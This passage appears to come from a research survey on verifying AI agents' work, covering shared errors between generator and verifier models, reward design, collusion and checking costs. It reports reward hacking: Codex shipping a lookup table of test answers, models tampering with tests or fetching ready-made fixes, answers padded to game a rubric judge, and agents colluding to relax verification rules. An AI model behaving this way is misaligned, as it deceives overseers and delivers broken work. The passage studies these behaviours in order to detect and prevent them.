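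Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Average similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and harder questions explained little of the increase. If the trend continues, a verifier from another developer will provide less protection as both models improve. But the models tested are early by 2026 standards, the similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions, and Goel and colleagues say they have shown correlation, not causation.

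Two studies from 2026 support the finding on judges, with caveats about its size. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 comparisons of answers by four families of open-weight models. They found that a common measure of favouritism mostly reflects how good each family's answers are. When they instead compared how different judges treated the same family, judges favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Answer order was a bigger problem, since swapping the two answers reversed the verdict on 55.4% of pairs.

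*Verification Mirage* (2026) examines whether models accept wrong answers, rather than which of two answers they prefer, using questions about medical images. Models checked answers without knowing which model had written them. The analysis covered only wrong answers and adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were. The verifiers still accepted their own errors more readily than those of other models.

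### When ten rollouts agree on a wrong answer

Zhang and colleagues studied longer tasks with VeriHarness, which uses the same model as generator and verifier. They examined 1,692 claims from Claude Opus 4.8's rollouts on 434 APEX-Agents tasks. All ten rollouts agreed on 917 claims, and 34% of the agreed values were wrong. The rollouts disagreed on the other 775. At least one rollout gave a correct answer for 74% of these disputed claims, but the most frequent answer was right for only 47%. Agreement is therefore some evidence that a value is right, but too weak to replace checking.

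The gain from selection was 0.6 points on tasks where all ten answers matched and 6.1 points where they differed. Among tasks where they differed, the gain rose from 4.5 points with little disagreement to 7.7 with a moderate amount. Part of the gap between 0.6 and 6.1 is unavoidable, since choosing among ten identical answers cannot change the answer.

VeriHarness's consensus challenger looks for errors in claims the rollouts agree on, but it still missed many. In about 70% of the missed errors, it had checked a correct intermediate result, while the mistake was in a later step. On the bookkeeping program, for example, a verifier could recalculate every converted invoice, find them all correct and stop at the same point as the rollouts, without checking the next step, where the program adds a credit note that it should subtract.

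The challenger never rejected a claim that all ten rollouts got right. Perhaps it could search further without raising many false alarms, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this. They also used Opus to match the challenger's notes with the graded items, so the 70% figure depends on the same model's judgement.

### What a fresh context can and cannot fix

A verifier started in a new session doesn't see the generator's reasoning. It also receives the generator's answer as input rather than as its own earlier output, which can make errors easier to correct. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this second effect by placing the same error either in a model's own earlier answer or in the user's message. Fourteen open-weight models not trained for long reasoning reached the right answer only about a third as often when the error was in their own answer. Missing knowledge often wasn't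 the cause, and adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference.

Tsui had inserted these errors or taken them from other models. Tsui also tested errors that the models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these errors appeared in a fresh context, as part of the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A fresh context is still worthwhile because it is simple to arrange. The models had no tools, so the result does not show how many errors they would have caught by running a program or opening a source file.

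Asking the same model to express its check in a different form also helps a little. In the experiment with formal specifications, using two different languages lowered the share of wrong pairs with the same meaning from 25.2% to 21.9% on HumanEval+, and from 10.1% to 5.7% on LiveCodeBench. For the bookkeeping program, the verifier could calculate the closing balances in whole cents instead of copying the program's method. That might expose the rounding error but would not expose the misreading of "the same statement".

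### A verifier from another model family

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of this remedy, covering 37 models on nine benchmarks. It measures "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the earlier arithmetic, the verifier with independent errors has a gain of 91.3 − 70 = 21.3 points, and the one with shared errors has a gain of 7.8 points.

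Verification helped most when the verifier came from a different model family and least when a model checked its own answers. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the generator's. Models with strong reasoning training gained almost nothing from checking themselves. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second pass by the same model may therefore mostly repeat earlier checks.

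Some of the advantage of checking across model families may come from differences in model strength. A strong model that checks other families often checks weaker models, whose answers leave more room for improvement and whose errors may be easier to spot. *Verification Mirage* accounts for such differences and still finds that models are lenient towards their own errors, so differences in strength probably do not explain the whole advantage.

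Judges from different model families still make correlated errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data for online shops, found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. By Kohli's formula, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth at most 1.9 independent votes at the higher correlation and 2.9 at the lower one. The 21 configurations were worth about 2.6. This panel outperformed every individual judge, whereas Kohli's did worse than its best member on two of three sets of sentences. A mixed panel can therefore be useful, but a developer should compare it with its best member before paying for the other judges.

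A developer whose generator is already the strongest available model can use a verifier from a different model family only by choosing a weaker one. The repository evaluator in *The Verification Horizon* ranked programs much more accurately when it ran on some models than on others, so a weaker verifier could lose more accuracy than its independence adds. Lu and colleagues' results don't show which effect is larger on long tasks, because their verifiers judged finished answers without tools.

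### The case for letting a model check itself

Zhang and colleagues argue that the same model can find its own errors because checking gives it a different task and different information. A generator has to make hundreds of decisions, while a verifier can concentrate on one claim. Several rollouts can reveal alternatives missing from a single attempt, and a source file may contradict a figure that the model was confident in when it wrote the report.

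VeriHarness's gains support this, since its verifier was no more capable than its generator. The largest gain came with Opus on APEX-Agents, where selection alone improved on a single rollout by 5.4 points, and selection with revision by 11.7.

This is consistent with the studies in which self-checking failed. Lu and colleagues and Tsui gave their verifiers nothing new to look at, whereas VeriHarness could open source files and run code. The agent without VeriHarness's procedure made smaller gains, so access alone was not enough. The verifier also has to choose the right check, and it may share the generator's blind spot when it does. Zhang and colleagues did not test a verifier from another model family, so their experiment does not show whether a different model would have caught more errors.

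For the bookkeeping program, the most useful outside evidence would be two real downloads of the same bank statement. Importing both would double the payments, however the verifier had read the specification. If the workspace contains only one download, a verifier from another model family might think to create a second version with a different time in it, but it might also read "the same statement" as the generator did. If the developer can get such evidence, it would probably help more than a second model.

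### Planted faults and checks learned from past misses

Developers can measure a verifier with planted faults, but this does not by itself reduce the errors it shares with the generator, and it can give false reassurance. If a developer plants a fault by removing the duplicate check, the verifier will catch it by importing one file twice, but it will still accept the version that compares checksums. Han therefore recommends measuring a verifier on the generator's own errors. When there are too few of these, a developer can copy one that the verifier has missed into other programs, for example by making each program recognise duplicates by checksum.

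The developer can also use an error the verifier missed to write an instruction for later runs. When Opus wrote its own skills for VeriHarness, it could see where the verifier had confirmed a value that the grader marked wrong. In separate runs on APEX-Agents and on business spreadsheets, it arrived at the same rule, that a recalculation matching the rollouts does not confirm their answer. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much of the learned skills' gain came from correcting shared errors.

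This remedy still needs someone outside the pair of models to identify the errors they miss. For the bookkeeping program, that could be a customer who reports doubled payments. The developer could then add a general check for requirements that treat two things as the same, testing each with two versions that differ in file name, date and format.

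## Collusion between generator and verifier, and generators that learn to please the verifier

Neither model gains anything from the shared errors described in the previous section, but training can change that by rewarding the generator when the verifier accepts its work. The generator then has an incentive to repeat any fault that the verifier misses.

Suppose the share of bookkeeping programs that the verifier accepts rises from 40% to 80% during training, but people who try the accepted programs find more doubled payments than before. Three different causes could produce this result:

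- The generator has learned what the verifier fails to check. For example, the verifier always tests repeated imports with the same sample statement, and the programs now recognise that file.
- The verifier has become lenient because training rewarded it for accepting work. It no longer tests repeated imports.
- The agents coordinate. The verifier accepts any program whose documentation contains a certain phrase, and the generator has learned to include it.

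The two agents can coordinate in this way without planning or discussing it. If training rewards both agents whenever the verifier accepts the work, it reinforces any signal that happens to come before an acceptance.

Stored copies help the developer tell the causes apart. The developer can give the current verifier faulty programs that an earlier version rejected. If it now accepts them, it has become more lenient. If it still rejects them but accepts new faulty programs, the generator has probably found gaps in its checks. To look for a signal, the developer can rewrite an accepted program's comments and documentation in neutral words and ask for a new verdict. If the verdict changes, the original text influenced it. If an earlier version of the verifier ignores the same text, the two agents probably learned the signal together.

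### When both agents gain from faulty work

In the table below, the generator earns 1 whenever the verifier accepts its work. The other rows show four ways of rewarding the verifier.

| Reward | Verifier accepts faulty work | Verifier proves a real fault | Verifier accepts sound work | Verifier rejects sound work over an invented fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Verifier, for agreeing with a trusted outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
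| Verifier, for faults that an outside check confirms | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Verifier, for the generator's success | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Verifier, for the generator's failure | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Rewarding the verifier for the generator's success means both agents benefit when faulty work passes. Few developers would choose this deliberately, but a shared reward for finishing a task has the same effect if the task counts as finished when the verifier approves the work.

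Rewarding the verifier when the generator fails removes their common interest, but the verifier can then earn as much for an invented fault as for a real one, with less work. A verifier trained this way can learn to reject everything. In RLAC, the adversarial method described earlier, Wu and colleagues therefore use a validator to settle each dispute and count invalid complaints against the critic. The outside check also has to test whether each complaint matters. Otherwise, the verifier can earn its reward with complaints that are true but trivial, such as a missing comment. Requiring each complaint to cite a clause of the specification would exclude most of these.

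A verifier rewarded only for confirmed faults has a reason to keep searching, but it loses nothing by making doubtful complaints. The trainer can subtract a small penalty c for each complaint that the outside check doesn't confirm. If a confirmed complaint earns a reward of 1, reporting a complaint with probability p of being right raises the verifier's expected reward only when p − c(1 − p) > 0, which means p > c / (1 + c). With a penalty of 0.25, the verifier gains from reporting a suspicion only if it is more than 20% likely to be right.

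Only agreement with a trusted outcome rewards the right verdict in all four columns. But someone must know the right verdict during training, which is difficult for an eight-hour bookkeeping project. This reward can also fail when one model plays both roles. In *$V_1$* (2026), a model writes several solutions and scores pairs of them, earning a verification reward when its score is close to the truth. If both solutions in a pair are wrong, the model can gain reward by writing empty or obviously wrong solutions, because those are easy to score correctly. *$V_1$* calls this the "Empty Solution Loop".

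Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for a correct solution and another 1 for correctly judging its own solution. On a hard problem, its serious attempts succeed 20% of the time and it judges 70% of them correctly, for an average reward of 0.9. If it submits an empty file, the solution is always wrong but the model always judges it correctly, for a reward of 1. Training therefore favours submitting the empty file, even though the model rejects the file every time.

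### ReVeal: one model writes both the code and the tests

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReVeal*, designed their rewards to avoid this problem. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on contest problems. The model writes a program and then writes tests for it, each with an input and an expected output. A Python interpreter runs the tests, and the model uses the results to revise both the program and the tests. Three kinds of reward guide the training:

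- The final program earns five times the share of the problem's official tests that it passes, plus 1 if the output has the right format or minus 1 if it doesn't. Every turn receives this reward.
- The first version of the program also earns five times its own pass rate. Each later version earns only its improvement over the one before.
- Each set of tests earns the share of them that a trusted reference solution passes. It also earns the improvement in the next version of the program.

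Suppose the first program passes 40% of the official tests, so that turn earns 2. The model then writes four tests, and the reference solution passes three of them, which earns 0.75. The revised program passes 70% of the official tests, an improvement that earns 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. The tests are also credited with this improvement, so the revised program earns 1.5 and the tests earn 0.75 + 1.5 = 2.25, in addition to the reward for the final program.

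The turns that write code never receive the reward for valid tests, so the model gains nothing by writing a trivial program that is easy to test. It also gains nothing by writing a deliberately bad first version. Doing so would increase the later reward for improvement, but the turn that wrote the bad version receives none of that reward.

The reward for tests is weaker because a test that merely repeats the example from the problem statement is valid and earns the full reward, even if it could never expose a fault. Only the reward for improving the next program favours more revealing tests. In an earlier version of the work, *ReVeal* (2025), the share of valid tests rose from about 50% to nearly 90% during training. Either better understanding or easier tests could explain that rise.

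Training with *ReVeal* did improve the programs. The starting model solved 31.1% of problems on LiveCodeBench, and ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 32.8%. The model trained with *ReVeal* solved 34.8% with its first program and 38.7% after up to 25 turns, although its training used only three. In a comparison limited to eight turns, a model trained with the full set of rewards solved 37.7%, against 36.1% for one rewarded only for its final result. Revision also broke 1.32% of correct programs for the model rewarded only for its final result, and none for the model trained with the full set.

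This comparison supports rewarding the tests, but it doesn't measure how well the separate credit prevents cheating, because the simpler version had no test reward for the code to exploit. A more direct experiment would apply the test reward to the code as well and count how many trivial programs result.

After training, the model has no reference solution and treats all its tests as valid. Any misreading can then affect both the code and the expected outputs, as in the checksum example of the previous section.

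### When the score rises and the quality falls

*ReVeal* checks its tests against a reference solution, but open-ended work has none, and the reward often comes from a model that marks the work against a checklist. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of continued training against such a judge. They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to answer medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini's checklist marks as the reward. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger, more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 both marked answers to a separate set of questions.

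Both scores rose at first. For the largest model on the medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 percentage points from its peak. Answers from late in training were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria such as "well-organized" but added little content.

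The training judge was the same model throughout, so it can't have become lenient. The generator had learned what that judge overlooked. The stronger judge makes mistakes too, but Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias could not make its score fall while the training judge's score rises. A bias that grows as the writing style changes could, but the empty templates in the late answers make that explanation less likely.

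To fix this, they leave out a random part of the checklist at each training step. All 16 answers to a question are scored against the same reduced list, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. A template that satisfies one generic item then earns a reward only some of the time. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the largest model, in percent.

| Checklist items left out | Medical: peak | Medical: average over steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average over steps 400–600 |
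|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Leaving items out of the checklist slowed the decline but did not stop it. On the scientific questions, the score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak when about half the items were missing. Stopping the full-checklist run at its peak would have kept a model scoring 67.5%, ten points above the best late average. Finding the peak requires the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much per token, but a developer can use it occasionally instead of on every rollout. The experiment has only one run per setting, so the smaller differences may be chance.

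Near-duplicate items weaken the method. If three items ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar items as a group. This further improved the stronger judge's scores for every model size in both subjects.

If training left out the import requirement in half the steps, versions of the bookkeeping program that double payments would receive no penalty for it in those steps. A verifier that runs the program can do better by keeping the requirement and varying the test, with new payments, dates and file names each time.

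### A compiler made of stored answers

A generator can also exploit a grader without any change to its weights if the developer keeps generating versions and selects the highest-scoring one. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent can see and run one set of tests, which mostly check the specified features one at a time. A hidden set tests the same features in combination, as real use would. The difference between the two pass rates shows how far the visible tests overstate the program's quality.

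In one run, OpenAI's Codex had to build a compiler for the C language. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and delivered a program that looked up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program around the agent kept the lookup table because its visible score was higher.

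Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping results couldn't use columns from two joined tables. Zhao and colleagues count both cases as reward hacking, although they acknowledge that the database agent wasn't cheating deliberately. Either way, a model trained on the accepted program learns to write code that fails in real use.

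The largest gaps grew with the size of the task. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, but size alone predicts the gap poorly (R² = 0.21). Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap. Adding visible tests that combined features cut it from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but on the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points.

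An agentic verifier that writes its own C program would expose the lookup table at once. The database program would be harder to catch, because a verifier that tests one feature at a time would miss the same problems as the visible tests. The end-to-end checks described earlier would be more likely to expose it.

### The Qwen team's monitor for shortcuts

Some shortcuts can't be detected in the finished program. If a generator copies the official fix from the internet, the code may work perfectly, and only the trace shows where it came from. *The Verification Horizon* describes a monitor that reads traces during reinforcement learning on SWE-bench-style tasks.

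The Qwen team removed later commits from the project histories and cut off network access where a task didn't need it. When it then reviewed one model's training rollouts, it found that the model had still retrieved a ready-made solution in 4.3% of them. Of these, 72.3% passed the tests, compared with 60.0% of all rollouts. The model tampered with the test programs in 8.3% of rollouts, and 41.5% of those passed. This lower rate doesn't prove that tampering was useless, because the model may have tampered mainly on tasks it could not solve.

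The monitor checks each rollout against a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original pull request or opening a page that shows the merged fix. Each entry describes what evidence to look for, what could leak and how to respond. A rollout that matches a pattern receives a penalty. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent reads a new selection of traces, mostly from rollouts that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. The team then adds recurring new shortcuts to the list.

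The team compared models trained without the monitor and with it. The table gives the results in that order, as percentages of rollouts. A "clean" success passes the tests without triggering the monitor, and the total also includes successes through shortcuts.

| Benchmark | Successes through shortcuts | Clean successes | All successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.4 → 0.7 | 36.5 → 65.0 | 77.8 → 65.7 |
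| SWE-bench Multilingual | 23.8 → 0.8 | 50.7 → 66.3 | 74.5 → 67.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20.6 → 0.1 | 33.4 → 50.3 | 54.0 → 50.4 |
| Average | 28.57 → 0.56 | 40.22 → 60.53 | 68.79 → 61.09 |

With the monitor, the share of successes that involved a flagged shortcut fell from about 42% to under 1%. Total successes also fell on all three benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

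The same monitor defines the shortcuts, penalises them during training and counts them afterwards. A shortcut that isn't on its list counts as a clean success, and training rewards the model for finding one. The monitor may also flag honest rollouts in which the model only looked at a suspicious page, which would make the unmonitored model seem worse than it was. The fall in total successes is some evidence that the model gave up useful shortcuts, because a model that had only learned to hide them would probably have kept its old pass rate. We still can't tell how many unlisted shortcuts remain among the 60.53% counted as clean successes, but checking a random sample of them would give an estimate. If 8 of 100 used hidden shortcuts, the clean rate would fall to about 56%.

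### Evidence that agents coordinate

In the experiments with checklists, visible tests and shortcuts, the generator exploited a grader that gained nothing from being fooled. There is much less evidence on two agents that let each other's faulty work through. *PROVE* (2026) studies agents that verify each other and finds that colluding maximises their reward when they learn only from the outcome. The agents learned to collude during the task, without any change to their weights. After outcome feedback contradicted a rejection, they wrote reflections concluding that they should relax the rule for accepting work, and those conclusions influenced later verdicts.

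*PROVE* trains agents to resist collusion by giving a separate reward for each turn, based partly on whether the agent follows the verification protocol. Training cut the collusion rate of an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters from 65.0% to 1.0%, with no detectable change in the task success rate. The effect held with a differently worded rule, with other message limits, and when the other agent had no such training. The feedback contradicted rejections as often as before, but the trained agents were less likely to conclude that they should relax the rule.

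The result applies only partly to an agentic verifier. Agents that verify each other can trade approvals, but a verifier that only judges has no work for the generator to approve in return. This verifier could still learn to be lenient in the same way if it sees that rejections delay a shared task and remembers this in later rounds. *PROVE* therefore supports the concern about shared rewards, but its 65.0% figure is weak evidence of how often a separate generator and verifier would collude on a software project.

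A verifier can also be lenient without any incentive, as when the Qwen team's repository evaluator excused failed tests. A developer who sees such excuses should compare the verifier with its earlier versions before blaming collusion.

### Safeguards

**Separate channels.** Isolating the artifact, as described earlier, also removes most of the ways two agents could signal to each other. Shared folders, message boards and memory files need isolating too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages. Starting every verdict in a new session should also help prevent the behaviour described in *PROVE*, because the verifier loses any reflections about relaxing its rules. The program's comments and documentation remain a possible channel, so the developer should occasionally replace them with neutral text and have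 the verifier judge the program again.

**Changing verifiers.** If the trainer picks one of four verifiers at random for each rollout, a trick that fools only one of them succeeds 25% of the time. On a task that honest work solves only 10% of the time, the trick is still the better strategy. Rotation therefore protects easy tasks better than hard ones, and it doesn't help at all if the same trick fools every verifier. The developer also has to fix the verifiers' weaknesses as the generator finds them, as the Qwen team does with its list of shortcuts. But a verifier that keeps training can learn to be lenient, unless its reward depends on a trusted outcome or on confirmed faults.

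Rerunning the verifier's script for each reported fault exposes invented faults, but not real faults that the verifier doesn't report. To catch those omissions, the trainer can mix programs with known faults into the verifier's work and reward it for finding them, so that a verifier that accepts everything earns less. The planted programs must look like the generator's usual output, or the verifier may learn to be strict only with them.

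People should audit a random sample of the work the verifier accepted, because gaming and collusion both lead to false acceptances. Choosing work with suspicious traces helps auditors find new tricks, but it can't show how common those tricks are. Auditors need to run their own tests on the programs, because a lenient verifier's report will look reassuring.

Audits can also make leniency unprofitable. Suppose the verifier gains b each time it passes a faulty program. People audit a share q of the accepted work, find the fault with probability d, and subtract a penalty L when they do. Leniency stops paying when:

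q × d × L > b

If people audit 2% of the accepted work and find 90% of its faults, the penalty for collusion must be more than 55 times the gain to deter it. A penalty that large and that rare would make training erratic. Changing the verifier's reward to remove the gain is better, with the audit used to check whether the change worked.

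## What verification costs and how to budget it

Checking work by finding a counterexample takes far less time than doing it. A generator needs eight hours to write the bookkeeping program, while a verifier needs about a minute to import one statement twice and see the total double. That one counterexample shows that the program breaks its specification, whatever else it gets right.

Accepting a program takes longer than rejecting it, because failing to find bugs doesn't prove the program correct. A verifier that has found none must therefore decide how long to keep looking.

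*The Verification Horizon*, from the Qwen team, claims that for coding agents, checking work is becoming harder than producing it, but it does not compare the cost of its verifiers with that of its generators. In most measurements from 2026, a check cost much less than the work it checked. Both findings can be true, because a cheap check can still often be wrong.

The price depends on what the check needs:

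| What the check needs | Example | Cost compared with the task |
|---|---|---|
| A short test | Import a bank statement twice | A minute against eight hours |
| An inspection of the whole artifact | Trace every figure in a report to its source | Grows with the number of claims |
| A repeat of the work | Confirm that a new training method improves a model | As much as the task, or more |

For the last row, suppose an agent trains an image classifier for eight hours and reports that its new method raised accuracy from 88% to 90%. The verifier can load the saved model and measure its accuracy in minutes, which would expose an invented number. To find out whether the method caused the improvement, it has to train the classifier again with and without the method. If accuracy varies by a percentage point from run to run, it needs several runs of each. Three of each would take 48 hours of training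 to check eight hours of work. The verifier could shorten the runs, but the method might help only in long ones.

### More rollouts or deeper checks

If a developer produces N rollouts at price g and checks each at price v, the total cost is:

cost = N(g + v)

Suppose one attempt at the bookkeeping program costs $40 and 30% of attempts are sound. The developer can choose among three checks, each of which accepts 90% of sound programs. They then deliver one of the accepted programs at random, or nothing if the check accepts none. All the figures are invented.

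| Check | Price | Faulty programs accepted | Rollouts for $360 | Chance of delivering a sound program | Rollouts for $720 | Chance of delivering a sound program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | $5 | 40% | 8 | 49% | 16 | 49% |
| Medium | $20 | 15% | 6 | 68% | 12 | 72% |
| Deep | $50 | 10% | 4 | 64% | 8 | 77% |

The quick check accepts 55% of all programs (27% sound and 28% faulty), so only 49% of the accepted programs are sound, and more rollouts can't change that. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows the same limit in simulations of a verifier on real correctness labels. The chance that at least one sample is right keeps rising with more samples, but the success rate after verification levels off at a point set by the verifier's precision.

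The deep check has a higher ceiling, 79%, but with only four rollouts it has a 19% chance of accepting none of them. It becomes the best choice once the budget doubles. The example treats rollouts as independent, but real rollouts of one task often share faults, so extra ones would help less than in the example.

Deeper checks are easier to afford on long tasks, where each rollout is already expensive. When a rollout costs $40, moving from the quick check to the medium one quadruples the price of checking but only cuts the number of rollouts from eight to six. If a rollout cost $1, the same change would cut the number from 60 to 17.

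The results for ARBITER, the verifier from Deng and colleagues, allow a similar comparison with real programs. When ARBITER reviewed eight programs per problem once each, it picked a correct one for 76.8% of LiveCodeBench problems. Reviewing each program eight times raised this to 79.5%. Reviewing 64 programs once each, which takes the same number of reviews, gave 82.6%. The extra 56 programs are quick to generate when each is a short contest solution. If each were an eight-hour project, they would take 448 more hours, for a gain of about three points over reviewing eight programs eight times each.

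*When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) also favours extra attempts on short mathematics problems. It finds that as the budget grows, a developer should increase the number of solutions faster than the number of verifications. In the invented example, doubling the budget increases spending per check faster, from $20 to $50, while the best plan goes from six rollouts to eight. The right balance depends on how much accuracy a deeper check adds.

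*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* therefore starts with a small pilot to measure these rates, and a planner then divides the budget between samples and checks. On unseen tasks, its plans came within 0.8 percentage points of the best division in hindsight. The pilot should measure the verifier separately on easy and hard tasks, because its accuracy varies with difficulty and an overall average gives biased forecasts.

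### When the reward arrives late

In reinforcement learning, a slow verifier also delays the reward. If the bookkeeping program takes eight hours to write and another eight to check, the reward arrives after 16 hours instead of eight. A trainer that waits for it makes half as many updates per week, and the machines that run the generator sit idle half the time.

The trainer can avoid the idle time by overlapping the two jobs:

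- From hour 0 to hour 8, the generator produces batch A.
- From hour 8 to hour 16, the verifier checks batch A while the generator, still unchanged, produces batch B.
- At hour 16, the trainer updates the model with the rewards for batch A, and the new model starts batch C.
- At hour 24, the rewards for batch B arrive, but an older model produced that batch.

Updates again come every eight hours, but each uses rollouts from a model that is one update behind. *MOLT* (2026), which describes software for training agents, calls this gap the policy lag. If verification took twice as long as the task, the lag in this schedule would be two updates.

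The software can partly correct for the lag by weighting each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older model that wrote it. A token whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3 gets a weight of 1.5. But in experiments reported in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), models learned more slowly at the start when training admitted rollouts with a larger lag. Part of the lag builds up while a rollout is running and part while the finished rollout waits to be used, and a slow verifier would lengthen that wait.

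A check can also hold up training even when it needs little expensive hardware. In the theorem-proving experiments in *RLVP* (2026), the GPU was nearly idle while a proof checker on the CPU verified each step. *RLVP* proposes running many verifier processes for each GPU, which shortens the queue but doesn't make each check faster.

A verifier can finish each check faster by investigating several requirements at once. Sauron, the verifier from Sanayei and colleagues, groups requirements that probably depend on the same evidence and investigates the groups in parallel. It graded ten personal-assistant episodes one after another in 17 minutes, while another verifier, Gandalf, took 71 minutes.

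### What checking has cost in practice

Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 rollouts for their experiments with VeriHarness, which selects and revises the best of ten attempts. That averages roughly $4 per rollout across the two models, or just under $40 for ten attempts at one task. Choosing among the ten cost another $1.44 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $3.92 with Claude Opus 4.8, which added about 7% on average to the cost of the rollouts. The 7% is a rough estimate because they do not report rollout costs for each model separately.

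Other studies measure the share more directly. In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *Multi-step SWE*, timed an agentic verifier during reinforcement learning on repository repairs. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) had two models each make three attempts at every SWE-bench Verified task and then judge their own attempts.

| What the verifier did | Measured in | Checking as a share of generation |
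|---|---|---|
| VeriHarness chose among ten office-work or coding rollouts | Money | About 7% |
| Dockerless explored a repository to score one patch | Time | About 8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 chose among three of its own patches | Money | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose among three of its own patches | Money | 40% |

Rollouts in the Dockerless experiment took 2,308 seconds on average, and the verifier took 7.2% of the total time per rollout. That share would probably be higher for the bookkeeping program, because Dockerless searches the code without running it and receives a reference patch that shows one correct solution. A model trained with Dockerless's rewards solved 62.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 62.4% for a model trained with real tests. The timings don't include the time the developer saves by not building a separate test environment for every repository.

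A method can be expensive even when its check is cheap, because it may need extra rollouts. VeriHarness's selection gains about four points, but a developer who would otherwise have run one rollout must pay for nine more plus the check, which brings the total to nearly eleven times the original cost. Zhang and colleagues report that applying the revisions costs about three times as much as selection.

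In the same study, selection often cost less when an agent could open files than when a model was given everything to read. With Opus, VeriHarness's selection cost about half the estimate for majority voting, because voting required the model to read ten long rollouts. VeriHarness works in the same folder for many turns, so the model provider can reuse 86% to 91% of its input from a cache at a discount. Without the discount, selection would cost $5.40 with Flash and $13.06 with Opus. Running the procedure inside existing coding agents cost two to three times as much as in VeriHarness's own program.

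Sauron also saves money by retrieving short passages. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it read fewer than half as many input tokens as Gandalf. Sanayei and colleagues report that grading 100 episodes, with 2,586 requirements in total, cost $297.69 with Sauron, or about 12 cents per requirement, and $388.25 with Gandalf. Archipelago, which compares snapshots of the files, cost $2,058 and was no more accurate than Gandalf. A judge that read only the agent's final response cost $76.09, but its F1 score was 0.65, compared with Sauron's 0.96.

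### Why the browser judge plans everything at once

The Qwen team says the browser judge in *The Verification Horizon* doesn't choose its actions one by one because of the cost of running the model and the way errors accumulate.

An agent that chooses each action separately calls the model after every click and usually resends the whole history. Suppose the instructions take 5,000 tokens, each action adds 1,000 tokens of page information, and the test has 30 actions. The model then reads 585,000 tokens in total, although a cache would reduce the price. Planning all the actions at once takes one call of about 5,000 tokens. In either case, the judge model must read the recording.

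Errors accumulate because each choice depends on the ones before it. If an agent makes the right choice 98% of the time, it gets through 30 actions without a mistake only 55% of the time. With a fixed plan, a mistaken click can still spoil later ones, but the planner won't start exploring the wrong page. However, a fixed plan also prevents the judge from responding to an unexpected dialog.

### ARBITER's penalty for long responses

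Training can increase a verifier's token use. Over 50 training steps without any limit, ARBITER's median response grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens, and the share of aborted runs rose from 13.6% to 26.6%. Nearly all of these had exceeded their time limit. The median number of turns stayed at nine, so a limit on turns would not have helped.

Deng and colleagues therefore subtract 0.6 from the reward of some long rollouts. The penalty applies only if three conditions hold:

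- The rollout has earned at least 0.9.
- It is longer than the upper quartile of the rollouts that share the group's highest reward.
- At least a quarter of the group shares that reward.

Suppose three of eight rollouts receive a reward of 1.00, with lengths of 12,000, 16,000 and 30,000 tokens. The upper quartile of these lengths is 23,000, so the longest rollout's reward falls to 0.40. Failed attempts are exempt from this length penalty, as are rare successes on hard problems, where the verifier may need more tokens.

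In one comparison run, the penalty applied at every step. The median response first fell from 25,900 to 17,200 tokens, and counterexample success peaked at 62.3%. The median response then fell to 12,900 tokens. By that point, aborted runs had dropped to 1.1%, but the median number of turns had fallen from ten to seven and counterexample success had fallen to 59.1%. The first reduction in length seems to have removed mostly waste, while the second seems to have removed some useful investigation. In the final training, Deng and colleagues alternated between phases with and without the penalty.

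### Ways to save, and what each gives up

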